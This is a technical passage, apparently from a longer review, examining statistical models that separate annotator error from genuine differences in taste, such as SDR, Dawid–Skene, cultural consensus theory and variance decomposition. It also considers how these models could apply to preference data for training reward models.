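The subtraction has a drawback when there are only two options. Suppose an item is hard enough that an annotator with ability 3 is right 60% of the time. The formula gives an annotator with ability 1 only a 17% chance, although someone who guessed would be right half the time. Another model that Wullschleger and colleagues test adds a guessing parameter, which sets a minimum chance of being right. A minimum of 50% would fix this for people who guess, but the model could no longer describe items that mislead people.

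With two options, both stages fit into one formula. Let s be the chance that the annotator's own answer is A, averaged over their mix of preferences, and let f be the chance that they report their own answer. Then:

P(label is A) = s × f + (1 − s) × (1 − f)

The first term covers annotators who prefer A and report it, and the second covers those who prefer B but pick A by mistake. On the easy taste item in the example, each of the 60 has s = 1 and each of the 40 has s = 0, all with f = 0.95. On the hard objective item, everyone has s = 1 and f = 0.6.

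### Why either stage could explain everything

A first version of the model gave each annotator a separate set of preference weights, and it could explain the same labels in very different ways. It could treat all annotators as able enough never to make mistakes and fit each one's preferences to their labels. Or it could treat every annotator's own answer as the same and attribute all the disagreement to difficulty. Jin and Zhu call this problem *over-parameterisation*, meaning that the model has more adjustable quantities than the data can determine.

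For a single item, the combined formula can give the same probability for different reasons. A 60% chance of choosing A can come from s = 1 and f = 0.6 (pure difficulty), s = 0.6 and f = 1 (no slips), or s = 0.7 and f = 0.75 (a mixture of difficulty and disagreement).

Jin and Zhu solved this by no longer giving each annotator separate weights. In the final version, all annotators share the same M preferences and differ only in how they mix them. With 200 annotators, two options and two preferences, the model has four weights plus one free mixing share per annotator. If an annotator disagrees with everyone else on one item, the model can now count that as a difference in taste only if it fits a preference that also explains other answers.

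The model limits the mixes further with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone looks at the labels. The prior is a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over lists of shares that add up to 1. Its setting, α, is unrelated to the ability αᵢ in GLAD. When there are two preferences and α is 1 for both, every mix is equally plausible. When α is below 1, the prior is *sparse*, meaning that it favours mixes in which one preference dominates. This pushes annotators towards a few distinct types. With α = 0.1, about 81% of annotators should have at least 90% of their mix in one preference, compared with 20% when α = 1.

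The prior doesn't fully remove the problem. Even when all annotators share one preference, the soft-max can give everyone a 60% chance of having A as their own answer, so the model can still assign randomness to the first stage that belongs in the second. The model can sometimes separate the two because ability matters more on hard items. Suppose two annotators have chances of 60% and 95% of reporting their own answers to an item. If A is everyone's own answer, they choose A 60% and 95% of the time. If their own answer is A only 60% of the time, they choose it 52% and 59% of the time. Detecting this difference takes many labels per item from annotators whose abilities differ widely.

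Differences in ability can also look like differences in taste. If a misleading proof has difficulty 1, mathematicians with ability 3 pick the sound version 88% of the time and novices with ability −1 pick it 12% of the time. Two groups with opposite tastes would produce the same figures. If ability is the cause, the novices should also do badly on other hard items, so the data must include enough of those items to distinguish the two explanations.

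Items with known answers help here too. The project can set every annotator's own answer to the known one in advance, so a wrong label can only count as a slip. This step adds to SDR, which Jin and Zhu designed for projects with no known answers.

### Fitting the model

The project observes only the labels and has to estimate everything else. Jin and Zhu alternate between two procedures.

1. **Sampling.** For each label, hold everything else fixed and pick at random the preference that the annotator applied, with more probable preferences coming up more often.
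2. **Optimisation.** Hold these assignments fixed and adjust the abilities, difficulties, weights and features to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, with a penalty for values far from what their own priors suggest.

Optimisation uses L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that improves many numbers at once by following the slope of the function. In the sampling step, the probability of preference m is proportional to the product of two quantities:

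(the chance of this label under preference m) × (Nᵢₘ + α)

Here Nᵢₘ is the number of annotator i's other answers that the model currently assigns to preference m. The chance of the label includes both stages, so it allows for a slip by the annotator.

Suppose an annotator has answered 20 other items and the model assigns all 20 answers to the first preference. The annotator now chooses B, which has a 10% chance under the first preference and a 90% chance under the second. With α = 0.1, the two products are 0.1 × 20.1 = 2.01 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the second preference gets only a 4% chance, and the model treats the answer as an exception. With α = 1, the second preference would get a 30% chance. If the 20 earlier answers had been divided 18 to 2, it would get 51% even with α = 0.1. So a single unusual answer has little effect on an annotator's mix of preferences, but a few that fit the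 same preference can change it.

Different solutions can fit the labels equally well. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the fit. The priors resolve this by specifying where typical values lie. Renumbering the preferences doesn't change the fit either, so "preference 1" in one run may be "preference 2" in the next.

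The reversed solution is more troublesome. Wullschleger and colleagues show that reversing all the true answers in the Rasch model and changing the sign of every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The same is true of SDR when items have two options, except that the annotators' own answers are reversed instead of the true answers. They avoid the reversed solution by starting from the majority vote and giving higher initial abilities to annotators who agree with it. That works for objective items, but it would give low initial abilities to a minority with different tastes. For SDR, it is better to use priors under which ability usually exceeds difficulty, so that most people report their own answers most of the time.

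### Choosing the number of preferences

Adding preferences nearly always improves the model's fit to its training labels, because extra preferences can reproduce random errors as well as real tastes. Jin and Zhu therefore choose M by removing one random answer from each annotator, fitting the model to the remaining answers and measuring how accurately it predicts the missing ones. They do this for 100 random selections, using the same selections for every setting, and keep the setting with the highest average accuracy.

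If all annotators share the same preferences, a second preference in the model can only capture noise, and predictions should get slightly worse. If groups of annotators have different tastes, a second preference should improve predictions, because an annotator's other answers then help predict their next one. But an improvement doesn't show that the second preference represents taste, because a group of novices who make the same errors would also be easier to predict with a preference of their own.

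The choice of M also depends on the priors for ability and difficulty. Suppose an annotator departs from their group's usual answer on 10 of 100 items. If the priors imply that people report their own answers 90% of the time, 10 slips are expected. If the priors imply 99%, the chance of 10 or more slips is less than one in a million, and the model will favor adding another preference to explain them. The model will therefore find differences in taste that don't exist if the priors make slips too rare, and miss real ones if the priors make slips too common. Jin and Zhu choose these priors with the same test on missing answers.

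### Sorting annotators into groups

A *preference group* is a set of annotators with similar mixes. Jin and Zhu find these groups with *K-means*, a method that divides annotators into a given number of groups so that each person's mix is as close as possible to their group's average. They choose the number of groups with the "elbow" method, adding groups until another one would bring the mixes only slightly closer to their group averages.

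There can be more groups than preferences. With two preferences, for example, one group might mostly apply the first, another mostly the second, and a third both about equally. Jin and Zhu found three groups on one task and four on another using only two preferences.

Many projects collect only three or five labels per item, so a group may have no members among the people who labelled a given item. SDR can still estimate what that group would answer by combining the group's average mix with the item's features, and it reports one best answer per group. If a project needs a single answer, Jin and Zhu suggest taking it from the largest group, which gives the mainstream view, or from the group with the highest average ability. The second option may be better when a minority of experts sees something that others miss.

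K-means will divide annotators into groups even if their mixes form a continuous range. The sparse prior adds to this problem by making annotators look like pure types, especially those who gave few labels. If an annotator has answered three items and the model assigns all three answers to the first preference, that preference makes up 3.1 / 3.2, or 97%, of their estimated mix when α = 0.1.

*GRASP* (2023) measures how much people in a demographic group agree with each other and how much they agree with people outside the group. A project can check its preference groups the same way, but it should use items that were left out when the model was fitted. Annotators end up in the same group because they gave similar answers, so they will agree on the original items even if the grouping means nothing. In the earlier example, annotators would agree on new taste items about 90% of the time within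 groups and 10% of the time between them. If the two rates are about equal, the groups probably reflect noise.

### The subjectivity score

SDR has no single parameter for an item's subjectivity. Jin and Zhu calculate their score, the expected number of distinct right answers across the groups, after fitting the model. The calculation repeats the following steps 50,000 times for each item:

1. For each group, pick a preference at random according to the group's average mix.
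2. Pick the group's own answer using that preference and the soft-max.
3. Count how many different answers the groups gave.

The score is the average count. The second stage plays no part in it, so an item shouldn't score higher just because people slip on it. If there are two groups and two options, the count is 1 when the groups give the same answer and 2 when they differ. Let p and q be the chances that the first and second group choose A. Then:

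score = 1 + p × (1 − q) + q × (1 − p)

Suppose the groups choose A with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. They differ if the first chooses A and the second B (probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or if the first chooses B and the second A (probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). The score is 1 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 1.74.

The score overstates subjectivity when people are undecided. If both groups choose A half the time, they give different answers half the time and the score is 1.5, even though the groups don't differ. That is higher than the 1.32 for an item on which the groups' tastes do differ and they choose A with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.7. The greetings that Ghafouri and colleagues classified as non-attitudes could therefore score as fairly subjective.

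Rewriting the formula shows where the 1.5 comes from:

score = 1 + p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The two middle terms measure how undecided each group is, and only the last term measures the difference between them. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the terms after the 1 are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.49, so most of the score above 1 comes from the difference between the groups. For 0.5 and 0.5, they are 0.25, 0.25 and 0. If either group's probability is 0.5, the score is exactly 1.5, regardless of the other group's probability.

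This weakness makes over-parameterisation more serious. On the hard objective item in the earlier example, the score should be 1, because everyone's own answer is A. If the model wrongly assigns the 60–40 randomness to the first stage, both groups have p = 0.6 and the score rises to 1.48, so the item looks subjective even though annotators disagreed only because it was difficult.

The score also gives every group equal weight, so a group of two annotators counts as much as a group of 98. It also depends on the number of groups. If every group chooses A with a probability of 0.9, the score is 1.18 with two groups and 1.34 with four. The score can be used to rank items within one project, but 1.4 in one project may not mean the same as 1.4 in another.

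A better measure is the variance of the groups' probabilities of choosing A, weighted by group size. For two groups, this is the product of their shares of the annotators, multiplied by (p − q)². If 60% of annotators choose A with probability 0.9 and 40% with probability 0.2, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.118. It is zero when both groups choose A with probability 0.5. This variance is the group-level counterpart of the persistent disagreement that Saravanan and colleagues estimate from repeated labels, so a project that has shown some items twice can compare the two. If SDR estimates a large difference between groups on items where repeats show little persistent disagreement, that difference probably reflects noise rather than preferences.

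### Applying the model to preference pairs

Jin and Zhu tested SDR on tasks such as judging images and documents, not on preference pairs. The model can be applied to pairs fairly easily, because a soft-max over two options equals the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Each latent preference therefore works like a separate Bradley–Terry model, in which uₘₖ × vⱼₖ is the score of response k. One preference might give higher scores to short responses and another to detailed ones.

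The main obstacle is that SDR learns each item's features and difficulty from that item's labels alone. A preference pair has two features and a difficulty, and one vote can't determine all three. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in many open datasets, each annotator rates a different set of responses. In one dataset it used, most comparisons had only one label.

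A project can avoid needing several votes on every pair by estimating the scores from the text, so that a label on one pair also affects the scores of similar responses elsewhere. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this by training several reward models together, one for each hidden group of people, and combining their predictions. But the weight of each reward model depends on the prompt, not on the annotator, and there is no second stage to account for mistakes. If some annotators pick flawed proofs by mistake, a reward model may learn to favour flawed proofs as if those annotators preferred them.

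Combining MiCRo's reward models with SDR's annotator mixes and second stage would give:

s = the sum over all preferences m of φᵢₘ × logistic(rₘ(A) − rₘ(B))

P(annotator i picks A) = s × f + (1 − s) × (1 − f)

Here rₘ(A) is the score the reward model for preference m gives response A, and f depends on ability minus difficulty, as before. If most pairs have only one label, the project would also have to predict difficulty from the text or estimate it by type of task, such as proofs or household advice.

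Researchers have studied the two parts of this model separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reviews studies that give each annotator a reliability parameter and others that fit reward models to individuals or groups. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), an example of the first kind, estimates reliability much as Dawid–Skene does, so it too treats unusual taste as unreliability.

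Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, come closer to combining the two. They group labels by the values behind them, for example using annotators' written reasons, and give each group a *temperature* that divides the score gap. A gap of 2.2 means a 90% chance of picking the better-scoring response at a temperature of 1, but only 75% at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature can describe a group whose choices are less consistent, but it only moves the chance towards 50%, so it can't describe a pair that misleads people.

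The reward-model version has the same over-parameterisation problem as the original. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some randomness, and the second stage adds more. A close choice between two good responses and a clear choice that annotators often get wrong can therefore look alike. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) warns that even without a second stage, mixtures of Bradley–Terry models can have more than one solution that fits the data, not counting solutions that differ only in how the groups are numbered. It makes sense to fit the model from several starting points and check that the same annotators are grouped together each time.

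Some preference datasets have enough labels per person to estimate a mix of preferences. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 3,603 annotators made a median of 67 comparisons each. Suppose there are two groups with opposite tastes, and people follow their group's taste on 60% of the pairs that divide the groups. If all 67 pairs divided the groups, assigning each annotator to the group whose taste matched more of their choices would place about 95% of annotators correctly. If only 17 pairs did, it would place about 80% correctly. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the project already knows which response each group prefers.

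A project could start by having several annotators label the same sample of pairs, including some proofs or factual questions with known answers. If SDR works as intended, it will estimate that the groups' own answers to the kettle pair are opposite and that few people choose the other answer by mistake. For the proof pair, it will estimate that the groups share the same own answer and that the difficulty is high.

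The known answers matter most when taste and error are correlated. Suppose the flawed proof is also the longer one, and people who like long responses choose it more often because its length impresses them. This fits the pattern of their choices on the kettle pair, so SDR will attribute their choice of the proof to taste, although they only missed the error.

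## How well the latent preference model works

Jin and Zhu tested SDR on ordinary crowdsourcing tasks, such as judging whether a document is relevant to a search or whether a photograph is beautiful. On tasks where opinions plausibly differ, the model predicted answers slightly better with two preferences than with one. This is decent evidence that annotators follow different patterns, but much weaker evidence that those patterns reflect taste. The detailed figures come from a February 2018 preprint, and Jin and Zhu published the paper that November.

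### One preference or two

Jin and Zhu classified four tasks as objective and ten as partly subjective. They compared versions of the model with one and two latent preferences by hiding one answer per annotator in each of 100 rounds and predicting it. A second preference should make the predictions worse on the objective tasks and better on the others.

| Task | Labels per item | Accuracy, one preference | Accuracy, two preferences | Change in points |
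| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Objective* | | | | |
| Order of events | 10 | 89.67% | 89.15% | −0.52 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 69.70% | 66.25% | −3.45 |
| Ducks | 40 | 84.27% | 83.88% | −0.39 |
| Matching products | 3 | 83.96% | 82.91% | −1.05 |
| *Partly subjective* | | | | |
| Beauty, first set | 402 | 67.36% | 69.44% | +2.08 |
| Beauty, second set | 402 | 69.14% | 69.98% | +0.84 |
| Sky in an image | 402 | 88.89% | 89.62% | +0.73 |
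| Building in an image | 402 | 89.97% | 90.26% | +0.29 |
| Computer in an image | 402 | 80.98% | 81.17% | +0.19 |
| Relevance, first set | 7 | 39.56% | 39.85% | +0.29 |
| Relevance, second set | 3 | 44.26% | 44.81% | +0.55 |
| Fashion | 3 | 75.17% | 75.89% | +0.72 |
| Facial expression | 9 | 71.81% | 72.03% | +0.22 |
| Adult content | 10 | 74.69% | 74.94% | +0.25 |

All 14 differences were in the direction Jin and Zhu expected, which would be very unlikely if they were pure noise. Adding a third preference never gave better results than using two.

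Most of the gains are small, though, averaging 0.6 points across the ten partly subjective tasks, and only one exceeds one point. On the facial expression task, 27 annotators and 100 rounds give 2,700 predictions, so a gain of 0.22 points means about six more correct predictions. Jin and Zhu report no margins of error, and they tuned the model's priors on the same held-out answers used to test it.

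The average gain can be small even if the groups differ greatly on a few items. In the earlier example of an easy taste item, where 60 annotators prefer A and 40 prefer B, knowing an annotator's group raises the accuracy of predicting their label from 59% to 95%. If the groups differed only on items like this, and SDR placed every annotator correctly, an average gain of 0.6 points would mean that such items made up about 2% of a task. SDR surely misplaces some annotators, so the true share is probably higher, but there is no evidence here that sharply opposed tastes divided a large part of any task.

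The largest gain is on image data with an unusual design, from *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought* (Tian and Zhu, 2012). Annotators picked the six most beautiful of 12 images, which SDR treats as 12 separate yes-or-no answers. But if an annotator followed the instructions, any 11 answers determine the twelfth, so the answers lack the independence the model assumes. Each image also had 402 labels, whereas preference datasets often have one to five per pair.

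### Accuracy against the supplied answers

Jin and Zhu also checked how often SDR found the answer marked correct in each dataset, using the answer of its largest preference group. They compared SDR with majority vote, GLAD, Dawid–Skene, a version of Dawid–Skene that groups annotators with similar errors, and the model in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010). They left out the image tasks because 60 images were too few to separate the methods.

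| Task | SDR | Best rival | Extra items SDR got right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance, first set | 49.98% | 46.97% (grouped Dawid–Skene) | 54 of 1,787 |
| Relevance, second set | 47.52% | 46.04% (grouped Dawid–Skene) | 9 of 585 |
| Fashion | 87.33% | 87.00% (Welinder and colleagues) | 13 of 3,837 |
| Facial expression | 64.23% | 64.04% (majority vote) | 1 of 584 |
| Adult content | 75.98% | 75.87% (GLAD) | fewer than 1 of 333 |

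Only the first relevance task shows much improvement. The 13-picture lead on the fashion data would be beyond chance only if the two methods gave different answers on fewer than about 44 pictures. The last two rows are practically ties.

The test also conflicts with SDR's premise that different groups can have different right answers to the same item, because it supplies one answer per item and marks any other as wrong. A good score therefore shows that SDR's largest group tends to agree with whoever supplied the answers, but not that the model has found the smaller groups' right answers. Jin and Zhu themselves point out that expert assessors disagree about relevance. A better test would supply an answer for each group.

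It is also unclear whether the preferences produced the gains, because SDR, unlike GLAD, also allows for items that mislead annotators. On the duck images, where one preference worked better than two, SDR got 69% of answers right and GLAD got 62%. The preferences can't explain that seven-point lead, which is larger than any in the table. To isolate their effect, SDR with one preference would also need to be scored against the supplied answers on the subjective tasks, and Jin and Zhu don't report this.

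### Predicting what annotators will say

Predicting an annotator's own label is a fairer test, because it doesn't require a single right answer. Jin and Zhu again hid one answer per annotator, this time in 15 rounds, and compared SDR with all the other methods except majority vote. SDR was the most accurate on seven of the ten partly subjective tasks and second on the other three. Its accuracy averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.6% for Welinder and colleagues' model, 70.2% for GLAD and 67.2% for Dawid–Skene.

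Jin and Zhu report that SDR ranked significantly higher than GLAD and both versions of Dawid–Skene, but its lead over Welinder and colleagues' model was not significant. Five of the ten tasks used the same 402 annotators, so the tasks aren't independent, and even the significant differences are less certain than they look.

The hidden answers all belonged to items that other annotators had labelled. SDR learns about an item only from that item's labels, so it has no information about a new one. This seriously limits its use in training on human feedback, because a reward model has to score responses that nobody has labelled.

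### Comparison with human assessors

To check the estimates for individual items, Jin and Zhu asked five students, three of them keen photographers, to rank the 60 images from the beauty, sky, building and computer tasks, once by difficulty and once by subjectivity. The students then merged their rankings through discussion and majority vote. Jin and Zhu describe the correlation with SDR's estimates as strong but report no coefficient in the text.

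A strong correlation for subjectivity would be easy to get, because 24 of the 60 images are from the beauty tasks, and almost anyone would rank those as more subjective than the 36 from the tasks about objects. If the assessors and the model both ranked all 24 beauty images above the other 36, but ordered the images at random within each set, the rank correlation would still be about 0.72. Project teams usually want to know which items within one task are subjective, and only a comparison within each task could show whether SDR can identify them.

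Part of the correlation may come from the score itself, which rises with the number of preference groups. Jin and Zhu found four groups on a beauty task but only three on the sky task.

### Whether the groups reflect taste

Estimates for single items are especially weak when there are few labels. The fashion task has three labels for each of its 3,837 pictures, or 11,511 in total. SDR estimates two features and a difficulty for each picture, so it estimates as many quantities for the pictures alone as there are labels. These estimates must therefore depend heavily on the priors, and a high subjectivity score for one fashion picture means little. The estimates of annotators' mixes of preferences are more reliable, because each annotator gave 58 labels on average.

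Even when the model estimates a group well, its members may not share a taste. One image in the sky task shows an extraterrestrial sky. SDR rated it as hard but not very subjective, and Jin and Zhu's explanation is that novices don't realise it shows sky. Tian and Zhu describe what is probably the same image, a view of space from the Moon, and report that a large group thought it was not sky. Those people may have understood what the picture showed but used a narrower meaning of "sky". If so, the disagreement was about the meaning of the word rather than skill or taste, and one sentence in the instructions would have settled it.

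On yes-or-no tasks, the groups may also differ in strictness. SDR has no separate parameter for how readily an annotator says "yes", so it can only represent this tendency as a preference. Some of the groups in the fashion task could therefore have the same taste in clothes but differ in how readily they say "yes". With preference pairs, an annotator may similarly favour whichever response comes first. Random ordering prevents this habit from favouring one kind of response, but the project can detect the habit only if it also records the order.

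Expertise is harder to rule out. The survey by Jin and colleagues states that an annotator's preferences are independent of their ability. In practice the two can be correlated, since a keen photographer may like different pictures from a novice and also notice more flaws.

It's also unclear whether distinct groups exist. Tian and Zhu examined the beauty data with their own method and found that almost every annotator had their own favourites, with hardly any visible groups. Jin and Zhu found their four groups with k-means, which would divide the annotators into groups even if no distinct groups existed.

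### Multidimensional annotators

Welinder and colleagues had already found groups of annotators without assuming that they differed in taste. Their model gives each image several coordinates, which stand for attributes such as the shape of a bird's beak or the colour of its plumage. Each annotator j has a weight for every attribute (wⱼ), a threshold for saying "yes" (τⱼ) and an amount of noise (σⱼ). For an image with attributes x:

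P(annotator j says yes) = Φ((wⱼ · x − τⱼ) / σⱼ)

Here wⱼ · x is the sum of the attributes, each multiplied by the annotator's weight for it, and Φ is an S-shaped function, much like the logistic function, that turns any number into a probability. The model separates noisy perception, strictness, and differences in which attributes people look at. It still assumes that each image has one true class, so it counts a difference in taste as bias or missing expertise.

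In one experiment, annotators sorted 200 pictures of invented creatures into two classes. The researchers told some annotators to sort by height and others by colour, and the model recovered the two groups from the labels. The groups came entirely from the instructions, which shows how easily annotators who interpret a task the same way can appear to share a taste.

In another experiment, 40 annotators per image labeled whether each of 240 images contained a duck. Some picked out only the ducks, some also accepted grebes, and some accepted both grebes and geese. The model got 75.4% of the images right, compared with 68.3% for majority vote and 60.4% for GLAD. Jin and Zhu reused these data as their duck task, on which SDR did better with one preference than with two, probably because the groups are nested. If grebes are harder to rule out than geese, a single scale of ability explains all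 three groups without a second preference. This result is correct in that it doesn't treat the confusion as taste, but a group of novices with an unrelated misconception would not fit on the scale as well.

### Schools of thought

Tian and Zhu drop the assumption of one right answer. For each task, they estimate how many people gave roughly the same answers as a given annotator, and model the size of that group as a product:

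group size = annotator's reliability × task's clarity

Reliable annotators tend to be in large groups, and clear tasks produce a few large groups instead of many small ones. This protects people who hold a common minority view better than a method that treats every disagreement with the consensus as an error. If 100 people did only tasks that depend on taste and always divided 60 to 40, the 40 would be rated two thirds as reliable as the 60, so they would still lose influence for having a less popular taste.

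The model doesn't separate difficulty from subjectivity, since both reduce clarity. In an experiment with 402 annotators, counting five people in a picture had a clarity of 69.4, and the two beauty tasks had 12.4 and 11.8. Counting 27 apples half hidden in a tree had the lowest clarity, 10.2, although the question has exactly one right answer. A project that used low clarity to identify subjective tasks would therefore have ranked the apple count as the most subjective. The method also requires every annotator to do every task, which rules it out for most large projects.

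### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists faced a similar problem when they asked members of a community about its beliefs without knowing the accepted answers. *Cultural consensus theory*, which dates from 1986, estimates how well each person knows those answers from how often people agree. In the simplest version, person i knows the accepted answer to a yes-or-no question with probability cᵢ, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. Two people then agree this often:

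P(i and j agree) = cᵢcⱼ + (1 − cᵢcⱼ) / 2

According to *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024), the theory sets out when agreement can indicate knowledge. One condition of the basic version is that everyone draws on the same set of accepted answers, which a project can check. In the earlier example of ten annotators, six with one taste and four with the opposite, two people who share a taste agree 82% of the time, which implies a competence of 0.8 each. Two people with opposite tastes agree only 50% of the time, which implies that at least one of them knows nothing, so no single set of answers can produce both figures.

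The standard check does this for everyone at once, by comparing the strongest pattern in the table of agreements with the next strongest. A common rule requires a ratio of at least 3 to 1, but here it is only 1.5 to 1. Later versions of the theory can estimate a separate set of answers for each group and the difficulty of the questions.

One of them, *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023), also addresses SDR's inability to handle new items. It represents each item by numbers from a pretrained neural network and learns how each group's beliefs depend on them, so it can estimate what a group would believe about an item that nobody has labelled. A reward model could use the same approach, but *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, notes that few machine learning researchers have used it.

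The theory does not separate shared belief from truth. If most people who read the flawed proof miss the division by zero, their preference for it becomes the consensus, and the few who noticed the error look less competent. This suits an anthropologist studying what a community believes, but anyone who wants correct proofs would still need a mathematician to check the labels.

### Item-response models that group annotators

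Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, use a model from test theory that handles strictness better than SDR does. Ten annotators each judged whether 3,000 social media comments about immigration were racist. They differed widely, with one calling 379 comments racist and another 1,575. The model places each annotator in one group and estimates how racist each group considers each comment:

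P(annotator j calls comment i racist) = Φ(λⱼθᵢ − γⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the comment's severity as the annotator's group sees it, γⱼ is the annotator's threshold, and λⱼ measures how closely their labels follow the severity. Two people can therefore agree on which comments are worse but differ on how severe a comment must be before they label it racist. The model put annotators with thresholds of 2.03 and −0.09 in the same group. On a comment of average severity, the first would choose "racist" about 2% of the time and the second about 54%. Judged by average agreement, they would seem to have very different opinions.

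The model found a group of six annotators and a group of four, and the two groups' severity scores had a correlation of 0.60. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 30% of comments are above average for one group and below average for the other. These contested comments contained more political language than the rest.

Cucco and colleagues report that allowing the two groups' scores to be correlated improved the fit, but they don't report how well a model with a single group would fit. Their evidence for a second group is therefore less direct than Jin and Zhu's, which comes from comparing one preference with two. The model also has no term for careless answers, though the researchers plan to add one. Like SDR, it can't show whether the groups hold different values or just read the word "racist" differently.

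### Tests on preference data

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tested SDR, or any other model that estimates both annotators' tastes and items' difficulty, on preference pairs. The closest was *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), which studied how 1,394 PRISM participants used the rating scale. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then adjusted the model's scores for each person using an offset for how high that person's scores are in general and a slope for how widely they spread. For people with few ratings, the method pulls both the offset and the slope towards the average.

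The adjustment reduced the typical error in predicting a score from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Most of this gain remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so it came mainly from learning that some people give higher scores than others. The adjusted model picked the preferred response in a pair exactly as often as before, 68.3% of the time, because stretching or shifting all of a person's scores doesn't change their order. The study is good evidence that people use the slider differently, but it doesn't test whether they want different responses.

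SDR may also face a theoretical obstacle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. If the proof covers only isolated comparisons, and not annotators who each make many, linking each person's answers may be enough to identify the types.

A fairly cheap direct test would be to fit SDR to 200 preference pairs that the same 50 annotators have all labelled, some with hidden errors and some that differ only in style. The annotators would then be shown the errors and asked to label the pairs again. If the model works, those it identified as having made mistakes should change their answers, while those it identified as having different tastes should not.

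## Dividing disagreement among items, annotators and pairs of annotators

SDR estimates a difficulty for every item and a mix of tastes for every annotator. *Variance decomposition* is simpler and estimates how much of the variation across the whole dataset comes from the items, how much from the annotators, and how much from particular annotators reading particular items in their own way. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) took the method from psychology and survey research and applied it to a dataset of language labels. They concluded that the annotators were better described as having their own right answers than as missing a shared one, but their numbers are inconclusive on this point.

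### Four sources of variation

| Source | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item difficulty | Some items cause mistakes whoever labels them | A proof with a well-hidden error |
| Stable annotator tendency | Some annotators make more mistakes, or are stricter, on every item | Someone who can't follow algebra |
| Passing noise | The same annotator answers differently on another occasion | A tired annotator clicks the wrong button |
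| Own reading of an item | An annotator has a settled view of this item that differs from other people's | Someone who wants the long kettle response |

An annotator's own reading of an item is the closest of these sources of disagreement to subjectivity. It is also the hardest to measure, because it can be separated from passing noise only if the same annotator labels the same item more than once.

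Chew and colleagues estimate the sources with a *mixed-effects logistic model*. It predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a sum of shifts:

log-odds of the outcome = average + item's shift + annotator's shift

The log-odds of an outcome with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). Suppose the outcome is an annotator approving someone's answer, and the average log-odds are 2.2, or a 90% chance. A strict annotator with a shift of −1 would approve 77% of answers on a typical item. On a confusing item that also has a shift of −1, the same annotator would approve 55%.

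The model usually treats the shifts of items and annotators as *random effects*, which means it assumes that they come from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's variance. A variance of zero for annotators would mean that they all behave alike. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* explains that treating annotators as random effects also pulls the estimates for those with few labels towards the average. The model estimates a *fixed effect* as a separate number, without assuming a bell curve. Researchers use fixed effects for measured features such as sentence length, and usually report them as *odds ratios*, where a ratio of 2 means that the feature doubles the odds.

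### The VariErr dataset

The labels come from VariErr, which Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe in *VariErr NLI*. The task is natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether a sentence is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or undetermined (neutral) given another sentence, the premise. Four annotators (three master's students and one of the researchers) labelled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, producing 1,933 answers in total.

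At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all the answers to every item, including their own, without names. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label. An answer is *self-validated* if the annotator who gave it approves it in this round.

One item pairs the premise that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, because the premise gives only a lower limit. One chose contradiction and one chose entailment, but both recognised their answers as mistakes and rejected them in the second round.

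Another premise says that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness, and annotators had to judge whether this means the students delight in it. After reading everyone's reasons, two annotators accepted only entailment, because they took savouring to imply delight, and the other two accepted only neutral. This looks like a real difference in how people read the word.

Annotators approved 89% of their own answers. Dropping the rest raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two annotators. So annotators' mistakes caused a good deal of the disagreement. But items still had an average of 1.5 different labels, sometimes because one annotator thought two labels were valid for the same item.

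Self-validation is like showing annotators evidence and asking them again, where the evidence is other people's reasons. But VariErr has no comparison group, so we can't tell how many annotators would have changed their minds anyway. An annotator may also reject a badly worded reason but still believe the label is right. Weber-Genzel and colleagues allow for this by counting a label as an error only if nobody who gave it stands by their reason. By that definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 items were errors.

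A label that few people chose was often not an error. Each VariErr item also has 100 labels from an earlier project, ChaosNLI. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked VariErr's labels from least to most often chosen in ChaosNLI, and 35 of the first 100 were errors, where about 15 would be expected in a random ranking. When they instead ranked the labels by how few approvals they got from the other VariErr annotators, 47 of the first 100 were errors.

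### Errors against the consensus and against oneself

Chew and colleagues first counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, which they defined as the label with the most approvals. The variance was 0.55 between items and 0.09 between annotators. Features of the text, such as sentence length and the number of shared words, explained almost nothing. However, the odds of error were 9.05 times as high for ambiguous items, which raised a typical annotator's probability of error from about 6% to 35%.

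The size of this effect follows largely from the definition of ambiguity. An item counts as ambiguous if annotators approved more than one of its labels. Only one can be the consensus, so nearly every ambiguous item must contain an error, while an item on which everyone chose the same label can't contain any. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the measure from the labels, and they treat it as descriptive rather than causal.

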